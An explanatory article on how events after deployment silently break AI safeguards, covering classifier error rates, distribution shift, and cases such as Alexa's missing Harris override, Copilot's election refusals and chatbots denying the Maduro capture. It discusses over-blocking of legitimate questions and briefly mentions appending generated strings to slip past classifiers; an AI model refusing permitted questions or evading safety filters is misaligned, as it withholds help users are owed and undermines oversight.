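# How real-world events silently break the safeguards of deployed AI systems

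## What safeguards take for granted about the world, and when their failure is silent

Companies that offer AI products such as chatbots put safeguards around the underlying model to prevent harmful or misleading behaviour. A safeguard may block instructions for building a weapon, hold back a message that encourages suicide, or direct a voter to an election office instead of guessing at a deadline. Engineers build and test each safeguard for the world as it is at the time. Later elections, closures, new laws and new slang can stop it from working even though nobody has changed it.

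Most of these products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue and answer text. It stores what it learned in numbers called weights, which normally don't change after release, so the model learns nothing new by itself. Its training data also ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model may be used long after that date. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page where the company publishes its instructions to its Claude models, has an entry of 17 February 2026 that puts the reliable cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the beginning of August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 still served users in November 2026 with a cutoff at the end of May.

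### What stays fixed, since when, and who can change it

Current products usually combine several safeguards. In its account of preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI describes layers of trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and offline detection. The table includes the other common kinds. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product or service on a model, often one made by another company.

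| Safeguard | What stays fixed | Since when | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's weights | End of training | The developer, by training again |
| Input and output classifiers | The classifier's weights and its threshold | Its last training run | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Lists and manual overrides | Names, words, prepared answers | The last edit | Staff with access |
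| System prompt | Written instructions | The last edit | The developer in its own apps, the deployer elsewhere |
| Web search | The model's tendency to search or not | End of training | The developer; users or deployers can switch search off |
| Referrals | A name, number or link | The last edit, or the cutoff if the model recalls it from memory | The developer or deployer; an outside body keeps the content current |

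In the late stages of training, developers teach a model to decline certain requests. These trained refusals are spread across the model's weights, so nobody can correct a single one the way they would correct a line in a list.

A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that reads the user's message or the product's answer and scores it for harm. Its owner can retrain it without changing the main model, but this takes time, and news can change what people ask in an afternoon. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its biology classifier sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff took several weeks to rewrite the rules for what to block, get comments from experts, produce new training data from the rules, retrain the classifier and check that it still caught dangerous requests.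 The new version, announced on 7 August, cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. This was a large, planned revision, and a smaller one may be faster.

Lists and manual overrides are much simpler. A list of candidates or banned words matches only what staff have put on it. A manual override is an answer that staff wrote to replace the model's own answer to certain questions. Either takes minutes to edit, but entries go out of date if staff forget to update them, as happened with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

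A system prompt is the instructions that a product places before every conversation. Anthropic occasionally edits the system prompt for its own products, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these edits do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on its models. Those companies get the frozen model without the corrections and have to write their own.

Some of the corrections are needed only because the world changed after the model was trained. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise deny this, because its training data ended too early and it had learned that Trump's claim to have won in 2020 was false. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026. The Opus 5 prompt has a similar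 correction for events after that model's cutoff. It states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July.

A longer-lasting correction in Anthropic's prompts directs people who need help with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), whose helpline no longer operates. The instruction appears in prompts from February to November 2026, for models with cutoffs from August 2025 to June 2026, the latter given in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic does not explain why it keeps the instruction. One likely reason is that old web pages with the NEDA number still outnumber pages that report the closure. If so, a later cutoff alone does not remove an outdated answer.

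Web search can supply information from after a model's training cutoff, but only when the model runs a search. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched on 92% and 95%, respectively, of its test questions about candidates in that year's US midterm elections. They answered the remaining questions without fresh information.

Referrals send users to an organisation whose job is to keep its information current. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT began to show US voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles deadlines and polling places with state and local officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. Anthropic uses banners that lead to the same organisation's TurboVote service, as Tech Policy Press notes. A referral still fails if the product doesn't recognise that a question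 is about voting, or if the link stops working, as the NEDA number did.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Classifiers have error rates that one can write down exactly. Let x be a message, let y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is not, and let s(x) be the score the classifier gives it. The product flags the message when s(x) reaches a threshold t. Then

- miss rate = P(s(x) < t | y = 1), the share of harmful messages that get through;
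- false-alarm rate = P(s(x) ≥ t | y = 0), the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags.

If the product blocks what the classifier flags, a false alarm makes it withhold something legitimate, which is called over-blocking. A lower threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Better training can reduce both, but a trade-off remains in practice. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared commercial moderation services, small classifiers and language models used as judges. It found that systems good at filtering harmful content often block too much or slow the product down, and that some systems rejected harmless text because it superficially resembled harmful text.

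The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful messages are. Anthropic set Fable 5's biology classifier to block many questions that were very likely harmless, because it judged that one serious misuse could be catastrophic. An operator who expects one message in a thousand to be harmful will choose a different threshold from one who expects one in fifty, and that threshold stays in place after the actual rate has changed.

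Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. Even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate produces mostly wrong flags if nearly all messages are harmless.

### Three forms of distribution shift

All these figures come from a sample of past messages. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, names the assumption behind them stationarity: tomorrow's inputs will resemble the ones on which the operator calibrated the classifier. When the assumption fails, the result is distribution shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

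P_old(x, y) ≠ P_new(x, y).

The joint distribution factors as either P(y | x) P(x) or P(x | y) P(y), and the usual classification of distribution shifts depends on which factor has changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes what stays constant in the first two cases below.

- **P(x) changes**, while P(y | x) stays the same. This is covariate shift: different inputs arrive, but each still deserves the same label. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a bank that rates borrowers by income. Wages rise across the economy, and the old model slowly stops working.
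- **P(y) changes**, while P(x | y) stays the same. This is prior probability shift. In January a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza, though influenza looks the way it did in October.
- **P(y | x) changes.** This is concept drift: the same input now calls for a different decision. A bank tightens its loan policy, and an applicant who qualified last month no longer does.

These types of shift can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that one change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift unless one adds a further assumption. In the wage example, if prices rise along with wages, a salary of 40,000 buys less than it did and may signal a higher risk of default, in which case P(y | x) has changed too. P(y | x) also changes in the influenza example, by Bayes' theorem, since a cough in January is more likely to mean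 influenza. This change is easy to correct once one knows the new share of sick patients. *Shift Happens* contrasts it with concept shift, which is hard to adapt to because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

Concept drift can be hard for safeguards to detect because the messages may look exactly as before. When an eating-disorder helpline closes, requests for it read the same but the right answer changes, and no statistic computed from the requests can show that change.

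*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* distinguishes global shifts, which affect the whole population, from local shifts, which affect only certain regions of it. A news event will often cause a local shift, because it changes what people write about one candidate, drug or war but leaves millions of requests for recipes and computer code unchanged.

### When a failure is silent

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that only some shifts degrade a model's performance. A definition of silent failure therefore needs two conditions: the safeguard's misses, over-blocking or wrong answers now exceed what the operator accepted when the safeguard went into service, and every signal the operator watches remains within its normal range.

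The second condition depends on the operator as much as on the safeguard. The same failure can be silent at a company that counts flagged messages and obvious at one whose staff read a random sample of all messages every day. Few signals measure misses directly, because the classifier passed the missed messages as harmless and someone has to label them independently to find the errors. Leong notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until such labels arrive, and that periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks.

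An invented example shows how little an ordinary count may reveal. A product receives 1,000,000 messages a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Then an event replaces 5,000 harmless messages with harmful ones of a new kind, and the classifier catches 40% of these.

| Per day | Before the event | After the event |
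|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 2,900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 9,940 |
| Total flags | 10,890 | 12,840 |
| Misses | 100 | 3,100 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 52% |
| Precision | 8% | 23% |

Flags rise by 18%, which a busy week might also cause, while misses rise 31-fold. Staff who review flagged messages would even think the safeguard had improved, because 23 in 100 flags are now correct, up from 8 in 100. Overall accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.7%.

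In general, if n harmless messages are replaced by n harmful ones, and the classifier catches a share c of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of f, the number of flags changes by n(c − f) and the number of misses rises by n(1 − c). If the new messages had been of the familiar kind, with c at 90%, flags would have risen by 41%, to 15,340, and misses would have reached only 600. If the classifier could not tell the new kind from harmless text, c would equal f, at 1%, and flags would stay at 10,890 while misses rose to 5,050. An operator who watches only the number of flags therefore gets the clearest warning when the classifier catches the largest share of the new harmful messages.

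### Four conditions for blaming an event

When someone finds that a safeguard has failed after a piece of news, it is tempting to blame the news. The attribution holds if four conditions are met:

1. The safeguard worked before the event, on the kind of traffic it really receives.
2. The system itself did not change: the same model, classifier, threshold, prompt and software.
3. The event changed the inputs or the right answer.
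4. No signal that the operator watched showed the failure.

Strictly, the first three show what caused the failure, and the last shows that it was silent. Evidence of drift alone is not enough. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift in a model's input data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. Detecting a shift also does not show how it affects the model. In their experiments, which used real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it. An operator who sees unusual inputs on election night should check for a broken data feed before concluding that voters have changed how they write.

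Dates and topics help with the third condition. If misses start rising on the day of the event, and only in messages about its subject, the event is a plausible cause. A rise that began a month earlier, or that is just as large in messages about unrelated subjects such as recipes, needs another explanation.

### Failures with other causes

Deliberate evasion can produce the same symptoms. Leong lists both adversarial adaptation and ordinary drift in language as ways the stationarity assumption fails, and in both cases the classifier receives text unlike its training data. The difference is why people wrote it. A teenager who uses a new word for a drug because friends use it would write the same message if no safeguard existed, while someone who appends a computer-generated string of characters does so only to slip past the classifier. A large event may bring both kinds of message at once,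 and then only part of the rise in misses should be attributed to the event itself.

A provider's update to its model can also break a safeguard, even when nothing in the world has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures in AI systems, separates these silent updates from drift in the inputs. In its example, from March 2023, developers who used OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API reported that the model followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. No monitoring alert fired, and the change was discovered through developers' forum posts after about 168 hours. Because the evidence is users' reports, the cause is hard to confirm. Deployers face this problem regularly, since only the provider can say for certain whether the model changed. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated an update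 and found that 72% of the resulting classifier errors came with high confidence.

A safeguard can also fail silently because of its settings. Some operators judge whether messages are safe using reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Leong limited three of these models to 16 tokens, or word fragments, per reply. The hidden reasoning used up the limit, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would not flag the failure.

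In the remaining case, a safeguard fits real traffic badly from the first day. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) documents an example in detail, a classifier trained to detect text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, for use with language models at IBM. The data consisted of 40,000 Reddit posts, with posts from the SuicideWatch forum as examples of self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as examples of everything else. On posts held back for testing, the classifier missed 3.97% of self-harm cases and flagged 1.77% of the others.

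Zhang and Ren then ran the classifier on 20,000 records from IBM's internal logs of people using language models, which five annotators had labelled unanimously. It missed 64.04% of the self-harm cases. The published rates imply that the sample contained 89 such cases, of which the classifier caught 32, and that it also raised 74 false alarms. Precision fell from 98.13% to 30.19%, even though the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.37%, because self-harm made up about half of the test posts but less than half a percent of the logs. Accuracy was 99.35%, slightly below the 99.56% that a classifier would have reached by never flagging anything.

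No event caused this. The logs covered far more subjects than two Reddit forums do, and they included machine-written text. To test the effect of machine-written text alone, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the test posts, and misses rose from 3.97% to 30.15%. Part of that rise may come from lost content, since one of the paraphrases they print leaves out several sentences of the original. If IBM had first measured the classifier on its logs in the week after a widely reported suicide, the 64% might easily have been mistaken for an effect of the news. To rule that out, IBM would have needed a measurement on the same traffic from before that week.

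Zhang and Ren also used real traffic to repair the classifier. They ran the old version on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and added some of the false alarms to the training data as a third, neutral category. The retrained classifier missed 6 of the 89 self-harm cases in the log sample (6.74%), and its precision was 82.18%. Its new training examples came from the same logs as that sample, so the gain could well be smaller on another company's traffic.

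## Lists of names, fixed rules and prepared answers that go out of date

A classifier like IBM's may be right even about a message unlike anything in its training data, but a list of names or a fixed rule will miss any case its writers left out.

Let L be the set of things a rule covers and R the set it ought to cover. When someone writes the rule, L and R should be the same. An event then changes R while L stays as it was, and two kinds of error can follow:

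- if something enters R and is not in L, the result is a miss;
- if something leaves R and is still in L, the result is over-blocking.

On 21 July 2024 Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential election and Vice President Kamala Harris entered it. A list of presidential candidates from that spring was now out of date because it included Biden and left out Harris. Keeping Biden on it did little harm, since few people would look for reasons to vote for him after he withdrew, but the omission of Harris embarrassed Amazon six weeks later.

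### Alexa and the missing candidate

Amazon's policy was that Alexa should not favour any party or candidate. Its information team had therefore written manual overrides for users who asked for reasons to vote for Trump or Biden, and Alexa told these users that it could not promote a candidate. According to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, Amazon had not written an override for Harris because very few users were asking about her. From 21 July to 2 September, users asked Alexa 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris.

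On 3 September an account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa both questions. Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for Trump, then praised Harris's record and career. Fox Business repeated the test for *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* and found the same difference on the Echo Dot and Echo Pop speakers. On the Echo Show, Alexa responded to the question about Trump with the date of the 2020 election, so a check on that device alone would have missed the fault.

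Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video appearing and had an override for Harris in place within two hours. According to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), which drew on internal documents, workers blocked the answers first and took longer to find the cause. In the meantime, it emerged that Alexa would also give reasons not to vote for Trump and still named Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate, although he had dropped out in August. Amazon then audited the system and wrote overrides for all candidates and some other election questions.

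Alexa gave an answer that the safeguard should have stopped, so this was a miss. It is less clear whether Harris's entry caused it, because The Washington Post traced the fault to software called Info LLM. Amazon had added the software in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate, and at first it reduced errors on political questions.

The two explanations concern different parts of the product. Info LLM apparently let Alexa compose a persuasive answer, and the lack of an override let that answer reach the user. The upgrade alone does not explain why Alexa answered for Harris and refused for Trump. It also came more than six months before Harris became a candidate, and neither account mentions a change to the system in July. But the right response to a question about Harris changed the day she became a candidate.

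It is harder to show that the safeguard worked before Harris entered the race. If Amazon had overrides only for Biden and Trump, Alexa may have been giving people reasons to vote for Kennedy, who was also running that spring. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if Alexa was doing so, Harris's entry made an existing gap much more serious. The failure to cover the question about reasons not to vote for Trump had nothing to do with her entry.

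The failure went unnoticed until the video appeared, and the request counts gave staff a reason to leave Harris out. Ranking work by the number of requests makes sense when each wrong answer affects one user, as with a wrong song title. Here the harm came from the contrast between two answers, and one recorded comparison drew millions of views. Testing pairs of prompts that differed only in the candidate's name would have exposed the gap on 21 July.

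Steven Cheung, a spokesman for Trump, accused Amazon of election interference. A missing override would explain the difference in Alexa's responses without any such intent, but the evidence for it is second-hand. Fox Business relied on one unnamed person familiar with a briefing Amazon gave House Judiciary Committee staff. In the reporters' tests, Alexa refused both questions once the override existed, which fits the explanation but doesn't show why staff had left Harris out.

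### Google's rule about political violence

Google's autocomplete suggests ways to finish a search query as the user types. A safeguard kept it from suggesting assassination attempts on current politicians, because such a suggestion could seem to encourage an attempt. On 13 July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, users who typed "assassination attempt on" got suggestions about Ronald Reagan and Bob Marley but none about Trump, as Roytburg (2024) reported in *Google responds to Elon Musk's accusations of a 'search ban' on Trump*.

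Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, explained the omission in a letter to Senator Roger Marshall. The safeguard prohibited suggestions about "hypothetical political violence against current figures" but not about historical figures such as Harry Truman. It applied to whole categories of searches, regardless of what had happened to the person. In effect, Google treated any attack on a current figure as hypothetical, which stopped being correct for Trump on 13 July.

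This was a mild case of over-blocking, because anyone who typed the whole query and pressed enter still got plenty of news about the shooting.

Google told Roytburg that the protections had worked as intended before the attack, but Associated Press' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) reports that Google also said its systems were out of date even before 13 July. These statements can both be true if the safeguard gave correct results until the attack but Google had no working way to update it to reflect a real attempt. In that case, the defect was older than the shooting, and an attack on another current politician could also have exposed it.

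Marshall did not accept this, arguing in Fox Business' *GOP sen demands Google answer for omitted failed Trump assassination search results* that if autocomplete learns from recent searches, it should have adjusted to the enormous increase in searches about the shooting. Isakowitz's description of the system suggests why it did not. Autocomplete looks for common queries, and a separate filter removes those that violate policy, so extra searches only produce more suggestions for the filter to remove. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the Associated Press another possible reason. Such tools count queries over a period, and if that period is long, a recent topic may not yet rank as frequent. Neither reason explains why nobody at Google corrected the results during two weeks in which the shooting dominated the news.

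Elon Musk, who owns X, claimed that Google had a "search ban" on Trump. His evidence was a different query, "President Donald", for which Google showed him "President Donald Duck". Isakowitz attributed this to a separate bug that also affected Barack Obama and the query "vice president k". When Roytburg tried the same kind of query, neither "President Donald" nor "President Joe" produced any suggestions. The fault affects politicians of both parties and is unrelated to the shooting, so it isn't an example of an event breaking a safeguard.

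The search experts the Associated Press consulted saw no sign of deliberate suppression, but said bias in such a system would be extremely difficult to prove from outside. Posts alleging suppression still collected more than a million likes and shares, and the allegation led the chairman of the House Oversight Committee to announce an investigation that August in *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024).

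According to Isakowitz, Google began working on improvements after others pointed out the problem, so its own monitoring had apparently missed it. The repair took longer than Amazon's because Google changed the system itself instead of adding an entry by hand. On 30 July, typing "attempted assassination of" brought up Trump's name as a suggestion, but the suggestion disappeared when the user added "tr".

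### A warning label on a genuine photograph

The same shooting led Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph. The well-known picture showed Trump with his fist raised just after the attack. Someone altered a copy so that the Secret Service agents around him seemed to smile, and the altered version correctly received a fact-check label. As Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, explains in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Meta's software then labels any identical or almost identical pictures, and it labelled the original too.

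Software can copy a forgery's label to any picture whose measured difference from the forgery is below a set limit. This works if pictures that look almost the same are equally true or false, as is normally the case when people save a forgery at lower quality or trim its edges. The assumption fails when the forgery is itself a small change to a genuine photograph. A trimmed copy of the forgery may then differ from it more than the genuine photograph does, in which case no limit can catch every copy without also catching the genuine photograph, and someone has to enter that photograph as an exception.

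A false warning on a genuine picture is over-blocking, even if people can still see the picture. But it is a weaker example of an event breaking a safeguard. The label was only days old, and nothing in it had gone out of date. Any forgery made from a genuine news photograph could cause the same mistake, and Kaplan does not report how often this had happened before. He also does not say how Meta found the error, so it is unclear whether the failure was silent. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had a different problem with the shooting. It gave a prepared non-answer that, by Kaplan's own account, stayed in place too long.

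### Protected politicians in image and voice tools

Some companies that offer image and voice generators also kept lists of politicians whom users could not imitate. The change from Biden to Harris could have made these lists outdated in the same way as Alexa's overrides, but there is little evidence that it did.

In March 2024 the image generator Midjourney began blocking fake pictures of Biden and Trump, according to O'Brien's tests for *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024). Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests with Harris's name after she replaced Biden, but a test from just before then revealed another weakness. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024) reports that journalists at Engadget asked Midjourney for a picture of the US president and got four pictures of Trump, although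 Biden held the office. The request contained no name for a filter to match, and the model had learned to associate the office with its previous holder, so it produced a face that the company had promised to block.

The published evidence on voice cloning suggests that ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices did not lag behind events when Harris replaced Biden as the presidential candidate. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported in May that a British nonprofit had tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools. ElevenLabs' tool blocked all the American and British politicians in the test, including Harris, who was then Biden's running mate, so her move to the top of the ticket required no new entry. When ElevenLabs introduced the safeguard, it promised to cover candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections.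 A list that also includes running mates already contains some of the most likely replacements. The company now has a broader list of officials, candidates and celebrities, and in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) it promises to revise the list as events and new elections require, but it gives no figures on how quickly it does so.

The longest series of measurements comes from Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned 200 news headlines about eight US politicians into 400 requests for images and sent all of them to three image generators every week for 18 weeks. They started on 4 August, two weeks after Harris entered the race, so they could not compare her treatment before and after. The three companies handled the requests very differently:

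| Company | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|
| Stability AI | Blocked almost none until late October, then about 64% until two weeks after the election |
| OpenAI | Blocked 15–20% in most weeks and rewrote the rest to remove politicians' names |
| StarryAI | Blocked none |

Stability AI let through almost every request about any candidate until two weeks before the vote, so a delay in adding Harris would have been hard to detect there. Once it began blocking, it stopped 96% of requests about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians.

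OpenAI's rewriting replaced names with general descriptions such as "a Caucasian male politician". Only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name, and in most of those the Republican vice-presidential candidate J.D. Vance had become "a man named Vance". The method also removed the names of less prominent politicians, so it probably did not depend on a short list of candidates. A safeguard of this kind needs no new entry when a party changes its nominee, as long as the rewriting model recognises the new nominee as a politician.

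### Prepared refusals in Microsoft's Copilot

Companies also use prepared answers to stop chatbots from answering questions about elections. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which replied to many election questions with a fixed refusal and a suggestion to use the search engine Bing. They asked it 1,000 questions about the 2024 European and US elections, each of them twice, in ten languages. Copilot refused 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek.

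Single words also affected how often Copilot refused. In a smaller test in five languages, the researchers changed only the election terms in each question. Copilot refused 91% of the versions with American terms and 71.8% of those with European ones. Whatever method Microsoft used to recognise election questions covered some elections and languages much better than others, even before any event had put it out of date.

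Three months after the original tests, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the questions about the European election. The refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Microsoft had not announced any change, and the researchers found the drop by chance.

The refusals date from May 2024, so the repeat must have taken place after the European election in June. Microsoft may have relaxed the refusals on purpose once people had voted, or the safeguard may have decayed by itself. Nobody outside the company can attribute the drop to an event without knowing whether Microsoft changed the system.

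### Old helpline numbers

Like a list of candidates, a referral to a crisis line can go out of date. In July 2022 the United States introduced 988 as its number for people in a suicidal crisis, a change that *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (2023) calls a significant step forward. More than two years later, ChatGPT was still giving people an older number.

*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues. In late 2024 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and collected 9,000 responses. They mainly studied whether the chatbots answered dangerous questions directly. When a chatbot did not, they also noted whether it suggested a hotline, and found that ChatGPT consistently gave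 an outdated number instead of 988.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT was running GPT-4o mini in this study. OpenAI released that model in July 2024, two years after 988 went into service. The referral was therefore already wrong at release, and no event broke it while the model was in use. As with the eating-disorder helpline, the likely reason is the number of old web pages in the training data.

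The harm depended on which number ChatGPT gave, which Petrova does not specify. The ten-digit number that 988 replaced still connects callers to the same service, so a caller who used it would have lost little except the convenience of an easily remembered number. A closed helpline is more serious. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle mental health crises, warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress, but it does not measure how often chatbots do this.

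## News and election rules that a model has not learned

The suicide hotline number was already out of date when OpenAI released the model that gave it. A chatbot's knowledge can also be correct at first and become outdated because of an event after its knowledge cutoff. Training meant to stop misinformation may then lead the chatbot to deny true news.

Developers train chatbots to contradict false claims, since some users repeat rumours and others want a conspiracy theory confirmed. This usually works. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six AI models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, by asking them 50 leading questions in English about US elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that the models refuted the misleading claim in 91% of their answers and supported it in 1%. They did best on old allegations of fraud, probably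 because journalists had already checked these thoroughly.

A frozen model's training data includes no coverage of events after its cutoff. This makes a true report of such an event hard to tell from a rumour, and a model that has learned to reject unsupported claims may reject the true report too.

### Why missing reports mislead a frozen model

Whether a lack of reports counts against a claim depends on the date. Let E be a major event and N the absence of any report of it in the training data. If events that never happened leave no reports, Bayes' theorem gives

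P(E | N) = P(N | E) P(E) / (P(N | E) P(E) + P(not E)).

Suppose an event has a 5% probability before anyone looks for reports of it. If it would have happened before the training cutoff, it would almost certainly have been reported. The probability of finding no reports given that it happened, P(N | E), might then be 1%, and finding none lowers the event's probability to about 0.05%. If it would have happened after the cutoff, the training data could not mention it, so P(N | E) is 100% and the event's probability stays at 5%. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but if it treats the end of its training data as the present, it can wrongly count the absence of reports as evidence that a later event didn't happen.

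A developer who puts today's date in the system prompt may correct only part of the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's sense of the present by asking it for the current year and by having it continue phrases such as "In 2021 there". The first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was" marked the model's boundary between past and present. In 13 models not yet trained to be assistants, that boundary was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data.

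The researchers then stated a different year in the prompt. Across 351 target years, the models' direct answers about the current year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs changed in only 1.7%. The study covered 13 small, open models and measured verb tense rather than whether a model denies news. Still, the result makes it plausible that a chatbot could give today's date correctly but describe the world as it was at its training cutoff.

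On 9 June 2024, President Emmanuel Macron called a French parliamentary election for the end of the month, although the next one had not been due until 2027. This changed the correct answer to questions about the election date, which is an example of concept drift. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the company's model had training data only up to April and could not give accurate information about the new date. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and in an election banner, so that users would know to check official sources.

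Anthropic published one answer from before this change and one from after it. The first came from Claude Opus and the second from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October, months after the French vote. The comparison therefore can't show how much the new instructions helped during the French campaign.

After Donald Trump was shot in July 2024, Meta tried to keep its chatbot, Meta AI, from answering questions about the shooting. Kaplan explains that conflicting reports and conspiracy theories were circulating, including claims that there had been no assassination attempt. Meta therefore gave the chatbot a prepared reply that did not answer the question. This is a common emergency fix, but it withheld accurate news as well as false claims.

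Kaplan says that in a small number of cases Meta AI still gave wrong answers, sometimes asserting that the shooting hadn't happened. He attributes this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, and more generally to training data that ends before the event. He doesn't explain why Meta AI denied the shooting instead of giving the non-answer. The non-answer was a safeguard written for questions about the shooting, and it may have failed because Meta's software didn't recognise some of them. Or the denials may have come after Meta had replaced the non-answer with real answers.

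### Searches that never start

Web search prevents such denials only if the product runs a search, finds pages that are still correct, and gives them priority over what the model learned in training.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that began around 2 a.m. in Caracas. That morning Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked four AI products why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. He published the answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Quotations in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* show that he asked shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time and used the chatbots' free, default versions.

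ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused confusion. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also rejected the premise and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini answered correctly. Neither could have learned of the raid in training, so both must have used recent reports.

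WIRED described the wrong answers as expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, disputes this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Its staff put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the wrong answers to the software that decides when to search. Searches take time and computing power, so most products don't search for every question, and companies don't disclose how their products decide.

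Another possible explanation for the correct answer on 5 January is that OpenAI had already patched this particular problem. Marcus, who got a correct answer only a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, suspected this. If so, the Tow Center's test shows that the patch worked, but is little evidence of how reliably ChatGPT searches for other news. Either way, the cutoff explains why ChatGPT's model had no information about the raid, but not why ChatGPT failed to look it up.

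According to CJR, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer explained the product's failure to WIRED by saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". It therefore devoted less computation to the question, which could produce an answer from old data. If this is right, a filter against abuse disabled another safeguard by keeping the product from finding the reports that would have shown the question to be genuine.

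The Maduro case is better evidence of an event breaking a safeguard than most of the cases involving lists. Both companies advertised search as a way of keeping answers current, the raid changed the right answer within hours, and the published accounts mention no change to either product that morning. Those accounts don't show how well the two products had handled comparable news before, or when either company noticed the fault. The failure may have gone unnoticed until Barrett asked his question.

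Deciding when to search is difficult because a model can base the decision on the same outdated knowledge that the search is supposed to correct. A question about tomorrow's weather clearly needs fresh data, but a model may treat the question of who governs Venezuela as settled if its training data names the same president for more than a decade. Barrett's question was easier because it contained the news itself. A rule that the model must search whenever a user claims a major event it doesn't know about would have triggered a search, but it would also trigger many searches for things that users had made up.

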